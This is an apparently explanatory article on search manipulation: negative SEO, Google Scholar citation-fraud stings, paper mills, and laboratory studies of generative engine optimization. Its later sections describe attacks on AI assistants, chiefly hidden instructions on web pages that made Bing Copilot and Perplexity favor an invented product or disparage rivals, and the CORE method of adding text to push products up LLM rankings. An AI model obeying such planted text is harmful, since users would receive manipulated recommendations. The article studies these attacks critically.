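Nofollow doesn't help when a hacker controls the page. Google's current spam policies describe hackers who add whole pages to a site or insert hidden links into existing ones. They may show the spam only to search engines, so the owner is less likely to notice it. The site can then lose rankings because of the hacker's links. Google's *Manual actions report* says that a penalty for spam posted by visitors may apply only to the affected pages, but that too much spam can damage the whole site's ranking.

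In a Google bomb, many people link to a page using the same phrase so that the page ranks for that phrase. From 2003, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's biography on the White House website, which became Google's top result for the phrase although the biography did not contain it. The bloggers could do this using only links on their own sites. In January 2007, Google introduced an algorithm that removed many of these results, but it continued to use link text as a relevance signal.

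### Links aimed at rivals

Spam links can harm a rival only if the search engine punishes sites for the links they receive. In April 2012, Google launched an algorithm known as Penguin, which lowered the rankings of sites that it believed were breaking its rules, including through link schemes. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) estimated that users might notice the effect on 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish ones. Site owners cannot control who links to them, and many began to worry about "negative SEO", in which an attacker sends spam links to a competitor. (SEO stands for search engine optimization.)

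*Google's New Stance On Negative SEO* (Schwartz, 2012) reported that a Google help page used to say there was "almost nothing" a competitor could do to harm a site's ranking. By mid-March 2012, the page said only that Google "works hard to prevent" such harm. The change suggests that Google thought such attacks were possible, but it is not evidence that Penguin made them easier, because Google changed the wording before it launched Penguin.

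In a comment under Google's *A new tool to disavow links* (2012), a reader described managing a site whose owner had refused to build links. Someone pointed 1,000 spam links at four of its pages, and when Penguin launched, the site's daily visitors fell from 80,000 to 40,000. If the links caused the drop, a few minutes of automated work had halved the site's traffic. But Penguin changed the rankings of many sites at once, so this one could have lost visitors for another reason.

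Google and the SEO industry have disagreed about the threat from negative SEO. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts* (2013), Cutts, a Google spam engineer, called it possible but very rare. A year later, Search Engine Roundtable's *SEOs* (2014) found practitioners who thought it had become much easier, and suggested that the travel company Expedia may have been a victim. Only 11% of respondents said it never worked, according to a September 2014 Search Engine Roundtable headline. That figure measures respondents' beliefs, and some people in the industry sell link-cleaning tools.

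*Google Not Concerned With Negative SEO With New Penguin 4.0* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2016) reports that Google's Gary Illyes had asked for examples of negative SEO and had yet to see a real one. In April 2022, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google's John Mueller had confirmed that the company normally disregards hostile links, and that he said the real damage usually comes from hacked content. Google has much better data than its critics, but it also has a reason to play down the problem. None of these accounts includes anything close to a convincing test, which would send spam links to a random half of a large group of similar sites and compare the rankings.

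Google's disavow tool, introduced in October 2012, gives site owners some protection. They upload a text file listing pages or whole domains whose links Google should disregard. Victims must find the bad links themselves and may discard good ones by mistake. The tool may also help spammers, who could build bad links and disavow them if Google notices, as several readers objected at the time. Search Engine Land's *Google Launches Disavow Links Tool* reports that when Sullivan asked for a better way, Cutts talked about the chance to give a site a fresh start.

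Most sites don't need the disavow tool, according to Google's *Disavow links to your site*. Google recommends it only for owners with a considerable number of bad links that have led, or probably will lead, to a manual action, which is a penalty Google imposes after human review. Google's *Unnatural links to your site* also tells owners to try to get the links removed. Google may refuse to lift the penalty if they simply disavow everything.

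### Whether to penalize or ignore bad links

In September 2016 Google changed Penguin to devalue spam instead of affecting the ranking of a whole site, and to update continuously (Illyes, 2016, *Penguin nay là một phần của thuật toán cốt lõi*, the Vietnamese edition of the announcement). The previous confirmed update had been nearly two years earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Penguin 4.0, The Real Time Penguin Algorithm Is Live* (2016), so a site could have stayed demoted long after its owner had removed the bad links.

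If Google ignores spam links, competitors can't use them to hurt a rival, but a site that buys them for itself loses only their price when they are caught. Suppose that a batch of spam links costs $100 and Google catches 80% of batches. A batch that Google misses brings the linked site an extra $1,000. A batch that Google catches costs the linked site $2,000 if Google penalizes the site, and has no effect if Google ignores the links. Suppose also that a competitor gains a quarter of what its rival loses, and loses a quarter of what its rival gains.

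Under penalties, a spammer who promotes their own site can expect 0.2 × $1,000 − 0.8 × $2,000 − $100, which is a loss of $1,500. If the spammer sends the links to a rival instead, the rival can expect to lose $1,400. The attacker gains a quarter of that, $350, and has $250 left after paying for the links. The same calculation for both policies gives these expected results:

| Google's policy | Spammer promoting their own site | Attacker targeting a rival | The rival |
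|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize | −$1,500 | +$250 | −$1,400 |
| Ignore | +$100 | −$150 | +$200 |

Google could avoid this dilemma if it knew who had placed the links, but an owner and an enemy can buy the same ones. Better detection helps only if Google ignores bad links, because under the penalty policy it makes attacks more reliable. Even if Google ignores them, it would have to catch more than 90% of batches to make spam unprofitable, or more than 99% if automation cut the price of a batch to $10.

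Google now combines the two policies. Google (2021) announced an update to "nullify" link spam, but warned that it might still take manual or algorithmic action against sites that take part in link schemes. Google says that when its systems neutralize spam links, a site loses any benefit the links brought and cannot regain it. This hurts sites that depended on bought links, but not sites that gained nothing from an attacker's links. Manual actions still deter some spam, but they are fair only if reviewers can tell who was responsible for the links. The reviewers' error rate does not appear to be public.

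A search engine can also act against the site that the links come from. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Ignore Links From Sites That Spam & Violate Policies* (2026), Mueller says that Google may ignore all links from a site if some of them break its rules. This makes the site's links less worth buying without penalizing the pages they point to, but the site's legitimate links also lose their value.

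### Hostile mentions

A fact-checker can mark a link to a false story as nofollow, but mentions have no equivalent, and refuting a claim usually requires repeating it. If forty pages say that a herbicide does not poison dogs, a simple co-occurrence count will still include forty cases of the herbicide's name near "poison" and "dogs". A language model that reads the pages can often recognize the denial, so the risk is probably greater for signals that count words without interpreting them.

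PageRank ignores the criticism around a link, but an assistant can repeat it and harm the target. In *GEO Experiment*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive says that its only bad review in 24 years turned up in answers to at least one in three AI prompts about its brand. The agency suspects that assistants search for drawbacks to balance their answers, but the report describes one company's experience and does not test that explanation.

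An attacker can manipulate search results by publishing accusations in bulk. Dell's *Investigating the negative SEO threat* describes a private investigator's client whose website had disappeared from Google's results. Someone had built hundreds of sites that outranked the client's and accused the client of defrauding customers. The attack did not depend on a link penalty. The case concerned ordinary search, but an assistant that searched for the client's name might well have retrieved the accusations.

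Laboratory experiments have tested what happens when text that discredits competitors is already in a model's context. The agency's and the investigator's accounts are not controlled tests, and neither shows whether refuting a false claim makes an assistant more likely to repeat it.

PPC Land (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also reports that SEO specialist Lily Ray compared Google's warning about inauthentic mentions to Penguin. Google faces the same dilemma with mentions as with links. If it penalized companies for fake praise, an attacker could post fake praise of a rival to get it penalized. If it only ignored the fake mentions it recognized, a company would lose little by trying again.

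## Sting tests and audits of scholarly citation counts

Citations between papers can influence AI research assistants in two ways. The literature search tools behind some assistants rank papers partly by citation count. A language model may also favor papers that were already famous when it was trained, regardless of how the search tool ranks them.

### How literature tools use the counts

Google Scholar ranks documents by their text, their authors, where they were published, and "how often and how recently" other scholarly work has cited them.

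The Allen Institute for AI has explained the ranking in its free search engine, Semantic Scholar, in more detail. *Building a Better Search Engine for Semantic Scholar* (Feldman, 2020) describes a first search that picks 1,000 papers from about 190 million and a machine-learned ranker that reorders them using 22 features. Three of these are a paper's citations, its "key" citations, and its citations divided by its age. The developers constrained the model so that, all else being equal, more citations cannot lower a paper's score. How well the title matches the query still matters most.

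Citations also affected the ranker's training. Feldman discarded about a third of the click data because it didn't seem to make sense. Clicks could meet any of five criteria for making sense, one of which was that the user had chosen the most-cited papers on the page. To pass the final tests, the top results had to be in order of either citations or date.

Elicit, an AI research assistant, ranks papers mainly by similarity in meaning but also uses citation count and recency. Language models then review the top 1,000. The citation counts come from Semantic Scholar, according to Elicit's support pages. Keenious, another search tool with an AI chat, ranks more-cited papers higher among those that are similarly relevant. It also compares each paper's citations with those of papers of the same field, year and type.

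Tay (2025), a librarian, explains in the review *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* that this AI search tool reranks about 1,500 results by relevance and "research strength", which includes citation counts. In its Pro mode, only the top 20 papers go into the summary. A few extra citations could therefore get a paper ranked 21st into the summary, but would make no difference to one ranked 900th. Consensus also groups papers by whether they answer a question yes or no, and shows each group's average citation count.

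### Fake documents in Granada

In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) tested how easily they could inflate their own research group's citation counts. They invented a researcher, Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador, named after two cyclists accused of doping. They copied text from the group's website, ran it through Google Translate and split it into six documents. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group, which should have added 774 citations.

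They put the documents on a University of Granada web page on April 17, 2012, and Google Scholar indexed them on May 12. The researchers' profiles changed as follows:

| Researcher | Citations | h-index | i10-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado López-Cózar | 862 → 1,297 | 15 → 17 | 20 → 40 |
| Torres-Salinas | 227 → 416 | 9 → 11 | 7 → 17 |
| Robinson-García | 4 → 29 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 0 |

The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each. The i10-index counts papers with at least ten citations. Six documents could add at most six citations to any paper, which was enough to bring many papers to at least ten citations but few to the higher number needed to raise Delgado López-Cózar's h-index. The researchers point out that a more careful cheat would cite only the papers just below that number.

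The fake documents almost certainly caused the increase, because Google Scholar's alerts listed Pantani-Contador as the citing author, although a few genuine citations arrived during the same weeks. The documents also raised the citation counts of coauthors and of 51 journals. The researchers calculated that one journal would have climbed from 20th to 5th among Spanish-language journals.

Google erased Pantani-Contador two days after the researchers published their results, but took weeks to remove an earlier trial document that they had not mentioned. Google was evidently responding to the publicity and had not detected the fraud itself.

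### An invented author and 50 purchased citations

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, ran a similar test with AI-written papers. They created a fictional author at a fictional university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers about fake news, each citing only that author's work. Three sites that host papers without peer review (Authorea, OSF and ResearchGate) accepted them. The team could not open an account on arXiv, where new users need an address from a research institution or another scientist's endorsement.

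Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, making them the 36th most cited researcher on fake news in its listings. It also counted citations to papers that the team had listed in bibliographies but never written. The citation count from this kind of fraud grows quickly, because *n* papers that all cite one another produce *n*(*n* − 1) citations. Twenty papers can produce 380 citations, and forty can produce 1,560.

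Authorea deleted the papers two weeks after they went public, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations. A cheat could therefore post papers, wait for Google Scholar to index them, and then delete them to remove the evidence.

The team then paid $300 for 50 citations from a service advertised as an "H-index & Citations Booster". They supplied ten of the fictional author's papers, and within 40 days five new papers had cited them. Four appeared one after another in a special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. This purchase proves that citations are for sale but doesn't show how many researchers buy them.

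A cat named Larry Richardson became the most cited cat on Google Scholar. Almost a year later, *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (Richardson, 2025) criticized Google for apparently having done nothing about citation manipulation since then.

### Mills, cartels and invisible references

Paper mills, which sell fake papers, increasingly sell citations too. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the publishers' association ALPSP, describes packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations. Mills can place these citations in the many papers they produce. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over 20 years and notes that mills often cite their own products.

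In a citation cartel, groups of authors or journals systematically cite one another, with or without payment, which leaves a visible pattern of mutual citations. A single purchased citation leaves no such pattern, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that nobody can identify one with certainty from the citation network alone. Bulk purchases are easier to spot. The team compared reference lists across the journal that had supplied most of their citations and found 11 suspicious authors whose papers appeared in the same large blocks in several articles.

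Some fake citations exist only in the metadata that accompanies an article, not in the article itself. Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023) reports on these "sneaked references". One researcher gained 1,564 citations this way. The people who discovered the scheme wrote in ASBMB Today that the records had apparently since been fixed.

It can be hard to tell who is responsible for fake citations. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes preprints that reworded real papers, listed nonexistent authors and cited certain researchers heavily. One conference paper had 91 citations, all but four of them from preprint servers, and none of the arXiv papers listed as citing it did. The researchers who gained most denied involvement and asked for the preprints to be removed. The people who exposed the network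 acknowledge that someone could use such a scheme to discredit a colleague. Punishing whoever benefits would thus let people harm their rivals by framing them, as Google's penalties for spam links do.

### Invented references that become records

Language models can also inflate counts without anyone intending it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that no major database contained. Some real references always fail such a check, so they counted only the increase over the rate before ChatGPT. They estimate that four large collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

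Other estimates are much lower. ALPSP reports that one paper in 277 in early 2026 had at least one fabricated reference. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with an unmatched reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large studies and notes that one flagged a reference only if its identifier also pointed to the wrong paper.

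Peer review removes few of these errors. When Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references survived. Google Scholar then creates entries for some of the nonexistent works because other papers cite them. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found one such entry for a supposed 2024 conference paper, so an author who looked it up would have found apparent confirmation that it existed. The audit is open to the same error because it accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, which makes an invented reference more likely to pass the more often people copy it.

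Invented references mostly benefit researchers who are already well known. The real researchers named in them had on average 58.3% more citations than researchers in comparable genuine references.

### Whether models prefer famous papers

Models also favor highly cited work when they recommend real papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and looked up the citation counts of the real references they gave. The median reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the medians for the four fields were between 50 and 100. The preference was strongest in two GPT-5 models and weakest in the two models that invented the most references, so greater accuracy does not seem to remove it.

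Earlier studies found that models prefer highly cited papers, but their findings on the age of papers conflict. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) cites experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models strongly preferred highly cited papers and more recent ones. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT preferred highly cited but older papers.

A model could favor famous papers without looking up their citation counts, because famous papers appear more often in training text and are therefore easier for the model to reproduce. A professor asked for a few references would probably name famous papers too.

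*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) removed retrieval by showing the model 30 papers in each prompt, drawn at random from the same 120. Experts completed 53 of the prompts, in which each paper appeared about 13 times. Every model cited some papers far more often than random selection would and repeatedly ignored others, while the experts showed no comparable effect. Models evidently favor certain papers even when a search engine hasn't promoted them. This could be because the papers are famous, or because their abstracts are clearer or fit the prompts better.

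### From an inflated count to a changed answer

The sting tests prove that people can inflate citation counts on Google Scholar, but neither team tested an AI assistant, so it remains unproven that inflated counts change an assistant's answers. Elicit uses Semantic Scholar's counts, and a fake citation counted by Google Scholar may not reach Semantic Scholar. If it does, it still has to raise the paper far enough in the ranking for the model to read it, and the model then has to rely on the paper.

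Semantic Scholar released its 2020 ranker, so researchers could add 50 citations to a paper's record and see how far the paper rises in the results. They could also show a language model two papers that disagree, change only the citation counts, and see whether its conclusion changes. The recommendation studies measure which papers a model names, so they provide little evidence about which side it would take in a dispute.

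Fake citations can presumably raise a paper's position in tools that rank by citation count, if the tool's database includes those citations. The size of the effect is not yet known.

### Criticism and the possible remedies

A citation count can mislead even when no one has manipulated it. Suppose a paper reports that a herbicide is harmless to dogs, and 80 later papers cite it, 60 of them to explain why it was wrong. All 80 citations add to its count, while each new refutation starts at zero. Tay notes that older papers with positive results commonly have more citations than the recent papers that refute them, so a tool that ranks by citation count may put the refuted paper first.

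Software can try to classify the purpose of each citation. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) cites a description of scite, an index that displays the text around each citation and uses deep learning to classify its intent. A tool could then count the 60 criticisms of the herbicide paper against it. Classification would also catch some crude fraud. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 50 papers that heavily cited five suspicious authors, and in 18 of them the authors' work appeared only in the bibliography, where there is no sentence to classify. But a mill can easily have a language model write a sentence praising each customer's work.

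Another remedy is to count only citations from selected sources. For the same five authors, 96% of the citations from their peak year on Google Scholar were missing from Scopus, a database whose journals are selected by an independent board. For similar authors with ordinary profiles, 43% were missing. At those rates, 1,000 Google Scholar citations would shrink to 40 for a suspicious author and 570 for an ordinary one. But the team chose the five because they were among the worst offenders, so the filter would probably work less well on subtler manipulation. It also removes nearly half of honest researchers' citations, and may be especially unfair in computer science, where much of the important work appears at conferences.

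Excluding work without peer review would have removed the fictional author's 380 citations from preprints. It might not have stopped the purchased citations, which mostly came from a journal. The vendor claimed to place citations in 22 peer-reviewed journals, 14 of them indexed in Scopus. Weighting each citation by the standing of its source would make low-standing journals less useful to a citation mill, but would make a corrupt editor at a respected journal more valuable.

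Ibrahim and colleagues propose a warning sign called the *c*²-index, the largest *n* such that *n* papers each cite a researcher at least *n* times. The researchers they considered suspicious scored between 23 and 45, while 99% of scientists with at least 100 citations scored 12 or less. But the 50 citations they bought came from five papers that each cited ten of the recipient's papers, so the purchase alone gives a *c*²-index of only 5. A mill that spreads its citations over more papers can keep the index even lower.

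Tools can also check for retractions. Keenious excludes retracted papers and counts only citations from papers in its own index, so dropping a retracted paper should also remove the citations it gave to others. This works only once a paper has been retracted. *Beyond genuine collaboration* reports that only about 0.15% of systematic reviews from 2013 to 2024 directly cite retracted paper-mill articles. That is reassuringly low, but it doesn't count citations to mill papers that no journal has retracted.

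## Laboratory experiments on pages already retrieved

Most laboratory research on generative engine optimization (GEO) starts with pages that have already been retrieved. Researchers give a language model a question and a fixed set of pages, and record how the answer uses each page. They then rewrite one page and ask again. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) calls this the standard protocol for comparing GEO methods. Because only one page's text changes, a consistent difference between the answers must come from that text. But the protocol guarantees that every page is retrieved, and no page on the real web has that guarantee.

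### The founding study

The name GEO comes from *GEO* (2023) by Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues. They assembled 10,000 queries, with the text of the top five Google results for each, and ran their main tests on 1,000 of them. For each query, they gave the five pages to GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and had it write five answers.

A language model then rewrote one randomly chosen page in nine ways. It added quotations, statistics, references to sources or keywords from the query; made the text simpler, more fluent or more authoritative; or used more technical terms or unusual words.

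The main measure was the page's share of the answer. Each sentence counts toward the page it cites, in proportion to its length, and earlier sentences count more:

$$\text{share of page } i \;\propto \sum_{s \text{ citing } i} |s|\, e^{-\text{pos}(s)/n}$$

Here |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*, pos(*s*) is its place in the answer, and *n* is the number of sentences. The researchers scaled the shares to add up to 100%. If an answer has four sentences of equal length and each cites a different page, the pages get about 35%, 27%, 21% and 17%.

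Unmodified pages averaged a 19.3% share, close to the 20% that an even split among five pages would give. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, and smoother writing to 24.7%. An authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3%, and stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7%. The often quoted gain of "up to 40%" comes mainly from the quotations, since 27.2 is 41% more than 19.3.

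Some of these additions may have been false. In one example, the rewriting model attributed a figure on Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey by a research group, and the page's visibility more than doubled. Martinez points out that the experiment's design did little to ensure that such additions were true. A page with invented sources might therefore gain as much visibility as one with real sources.

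### Why "up to 40%" is not a gain in being found

Martinez notes that people often repeat the 40% figure as a promise about ranking in ChatGPT. But the experiment set two of the three terms that make up a page's chance of being cited, search and retrieval, to 1. It did not measure the third either, because it measured a share of the words rather than a chance of being cited. On the real web, if a rewrite also cut the page's chance of retrieval by 29%, that would cancel the whole gain.

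Aggarwal and colleagues repeated part of the test on Perplexity, where quotations raised a page's share from 24.1% to 29.1%. This makes the effect less likely to be peculiar to GPT-3.5. But they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them.

The paper also suggested that GEO could help small sites that struggle to collect links. When all five pages added references, the fifth-ranked page's share rose by 115.1% and the top page's fell by 30.3%. But the fifth-ranked page was already in Google's top five, and links help decide which pages get there, so a small site in 40th place would have gained nothing.

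### Later tests of the same kind of rewriting

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites with more than 1,900 queries in six domains, including news, shopping and video games. It measured how early the answer cited the rewritten page. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain brought a statistically significant improvement, all in product recommendations. No method significantly helped with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

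The best rewrite moved a page up by 0.36 places on average. Putting an unedited page first in the model's context moved it up by 2.77 places in the shopping test and by at least 0.70 in every other domain. Adding statistics, which had worked well in the founding study, moved pages down by 0.80 places on debate questions.

Puerto and colleagues argue that the founding study's position-adjusted figures already supported the same conclusion. This is hard to accept because those figures rose for eight of the nine rewrites. It seems more likely that the results differ because the studies used different models, questions and measures. For example, a model can write more about a page but cite it later in the answer.

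In both of these studies, a rewritten page could not drop out of the search results. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets a rewritten page drop out by running a small search engine over 171,003 web documents. BM25, a retriever that scores text by how well its words match the query, selects the top 100 passages. A reranker reorders them, and GPT-5-mini reads the top ten.

For each query, the researchers picked a random page from the top ten results, had a language model rewrite it without seeing the query, and ran the search again. They tested ten rewriting methods, first on the body text and then on the title, headings and other descriptive fields.

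| Version of the page | In top 20 after retrieval | In top 10 after reranking | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text rewritten (average) | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Body text rewritten by AutoGEO | 37% | 58% | 39% |
| Title, headings and similar fields rewritten (average) | 71% | 83% | 52% |

AutoGEO learns its rewriting rules from what AI engines seem to favor. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), which introduced it, reported that it consistently beat earlier methods. But in *SAGEO Arena* it lost the most, because it made pages much longer and diluted the words that matched the query. Other rewrites replaced common words with rare ones, so a page that says "somnolence" instead of "sleeping" no longer matches a question about sleeping.

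The damage from rewriting depends on the retriever. When the retriever compared meanings through embeddings, the average share of pages in the top 20 fell only from 68% to 66%, and AutoGEO did no worse than average. Google's FastSearch uses embeddings, so rewriting may do less harm there than the table suggests.

The drop from 100% to 84% after reranking probably also exaggerates the harm from rewriting. The researchers chose only pages that were already in the top ten, so even a trivial edit could push some out but could not bring any in. A comparison with trivial edits would show how much of the drop the rewriting caused. This problem affects the retrieval figures less, since they could rise as well as fall. Even so, the results give little sign that rewriting the body of a page helps it overall. This fits a live planting experiment in which page-level GEO features did not detectably increase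 success.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, looked at why assistants pass over pages they have retrieved. In their experiments, 43% of relevant pages received no citation. They compared 949 uncited pages with cited competitors and had a language model classify each failure:

- In 65.5% of cases, the page lacked the information that the query needed.
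- In 23.6%, the software could not fetch or read the page properly.
- In 5.4%, the page presented the information badly.
- In 5.5%, the cause lay outside the page. For example, the model preferred a source of higher authority, such as Wikipedia, that gave the same facts.

Authority may matter in more than 5.5% of cases, because the classifier assigned each page to the earliest problem it found. A page with missing information never reached the last category, even if the model would also have chosen a better-known site over it.

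### Two pages that differ in one respect

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) tested models on two pages at a time. They used GPT-4o to turn 100 product reviews into pairs of pages that differed in only one of 18 factors, such as whether the page gave a price. They then asked six models a question that both pages could help answer and recorded which page each model cited first. Every pair appeared in both orders, except in the test of order itself. With several wordings of each question and five runs of each combination, the experiment had 252,000 trials.

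The results are odds ratios. Here a ratio of 2 means the model cited the supposedly stronger page first about twice as often as the other, and a ratio of 1 means the factor made no difference.

| Stronger page compared with weaker page | Lowest ratio among the six models | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first, not second | 1,795 | Over 10,000 |
| On topic, not off topic | 221 | Over 10,000 |
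| Dated 2026, not 2019 | 14.4 | Over 10,000 |
| Gives a price | 6.26 | Over 10,000 |
| Gives evidence for its claims | 2.09 | Over 10,000 |
| Organized into sections, not dense paragraphs | 0.78 | 1.68 |

Only relevance and position had an overwhelming effect on every model. The paper describes price and date as equally decisive, with ratios above 100 in all six models, but its table shows a ratio above 100 for price in only two. The two pages in the position test were otherwise alike, so the models had no other reason to choose between them, and across the experiment 86.4% of answers cited only one page. The huge ratio for position therefore shows how models break a tie, and a better page in second place would have a much better chance of being cited.

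The owner of a page can easily change most of the other winning features. Updating a date or adding a price takes seconds, and the owner can claim evidence that does not exist. The experiment cannot show whether a trusted publisher's name would outweigh these differences, because the researchers replaced every brand and publisher with an invented name.

### Whether models judge credibility

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested whether models look for signs of reliability when sources disagree, as a careful reader does. They collected controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and found web pages on both sides. A model then read one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no" and had to choose between the two answers. A paragraph's win rate is the percentage of these pairings in which the model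 chose the answer that paragraph supported.

Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral left the win rate about the same or lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when the researchers added a sentence saying that the text was about the question, even though such a sentence contains no evidence. They compared each edit with a harmless one that thanked the reader at the end, so editing alone cannot explain the difference.

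Relevance therefore mattered more than these marks of credibility. But the models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, are old, and the prompt told them to use only the information provided. The text also left out web addresses and publication dates, so a model that would have favored a medical journal over a blog had no direct way to tell them apart.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) wrote pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and attributed them to invented sources. They first recorded which fact the model chose with no source named, then measured how much the attribution changed that choice. This controls for any tendency to choose one fact regardless of its source.

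Of 13 openly available models tested, 11 favored both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favor a newspaper with a larger stated circulation and an account with more followers. The models could read these popularity figures, whereas a model usually can't see the links to a page. If an assistant showed its model a count of links, the count might well influence the answer in the same way. The models could not check the figures, so the preference would be easy to exploit wherever a page supplies its own.

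Repetition was enough to overturn the preference for official sources. The researchers set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from social media users:

- When two different users each supplied a copy, every model moved to the social media version, by an average of 34 percentage points.
- When the same user supplied both copies, the shift was still 30 points, although nobody new had confirmed the claim.
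- When a single copy named both users, the shift was only 6 points, and the models continued to favor the government.

The models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. This is a serious weakness if a content farm can get several copies of a claim retrieved. Telling the models not to be influenced by repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preferences. The test used short tables and forced an immediate choice. A model with time to reason might notice the duplication.

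### Changing only the name of the source

Invented names show how a model treats a type of source, but models also learn the reputations of real sites in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models strongly preferred some real sources over others after controlling for content. These preferences were similar across models and depended on the subject. For example, models favored papers from the ACL conference in computational linguistics and from CVPR in computer vision. Instructions to disregard the source had little effect.

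Models also recognized a source by its brand name, web address or social media account, as long as these looked similar. This is useful when they all belong to the same organization. It also suggests that an imitator with a similar address might benefit from some of the original's reputation, though this would need a separate test.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. All 12 models preferred Walmart, ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

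These preferences could outweigh quality. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one. The model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a source it favored and the better one came from a source it disfavored. The rate was 2% when the sources were reversed and 19% when the model had no clear preference for either source.

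Those figures alone don't prove that the name was responsible, because items from a preferred site may be better in ways that the list of requirements missed. The researchers therefore took pairs of items and swapped only the names and addresses. In shopping, models were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose the same item under the preferred name, depending on the model. The increase was 9 to 21 points for research papers and 2.5 to 24 points for hotels, though some of the smaller differences for hotels could have been chance.

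A site's name therefore gives its pages host-level authority in the model as well as in the search engine. A marketplace seller or guest author on a preferred site would presumably benefit too, since the model receives the same address whoever wrote the page.

Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can develop. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of new cases where both products were equally good. When each shop had the better product in half of the training examples, the models chose the two shops about equally often.

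A model can learn to trust a name from a pattern of past quality, without any information about links. This trust can be reasonable, but it can also persist after the quality declines. If a new owner filled a respected site with farmed content, the model would still trust the site, at least until the developers retrained the model.

Missing information made the preference stronger. When a listing did not give a price, some agents reasoned that a favored shop usually had low prices. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the favored shop's advantage by 3 to 28 percentage points in all five models tested.

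### Text written to sway the model

Rewrites in GEO research are supposed to leave a page useful to readers. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, studied text meant to make a model favor one product over its rivals. Some of this text was hidden instructions to the model, and some only made exaggerated claims.

Researchers built 50 web pages about invented products and tested two live services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. Without manipulation, Bing recommended both of two similar cameras every time. When one camera's page contained an attack, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. The attacker's camera was already recommended every time, so the attacker gained by getting the rival dropped from answers.

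Against real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the attack raised the invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%. A page could also discredit a competitor, for instance by calling its website unsafe. Text on one page could affect how the assistant treated a product on another.

The experiment assumed that the attacker's pages would reach the model. Because the new pages did not rank well in ordinary searches, the researchers told the assistants to look on the test website. They also reported some success with more general questions, but a real attacker would usually need search optimization first. The systems tested date from 2024, and Microsoft said at the time that it was adding protections.

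Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, present CORE, a method that adds text to a product listing to move it up an AI's recommendations. They tested it on lists of ten Amazon products in 15 categories, always trying to promote the product listed last. With the best version of the added text for each case, that product reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

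Without the added text, the success rate was 0% because the models largely kept the products in the order they received them. The results are further evidence that position matters a great deal, but they also show that suitable text can overcome a bad position once it reaches the model.

CORE was tested under favorable conditions. The program had access to the query and the competing products, and it could revise the text repeatedly based on the model's ranking. A seller cannot know every question customers will ask or which rivals the search will return. The 80.3% figure measures how easily someone can steer a model when the list of products is known, and a one-time edit to a public page would probably succeed much less often.

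### When everyone optimizes

A method that helps one page usually hurts others. In the founding study the shares always add up to 100%, so when adding quotations raised one page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, the other four pages together lost nearly eight percentage points. Puerto and colleagues tested what happens as more pages adopt the same method and found that the average gain shrinks toward zero. This must happen when an answer ranks a fixed set of pages, because they cannot all move up.

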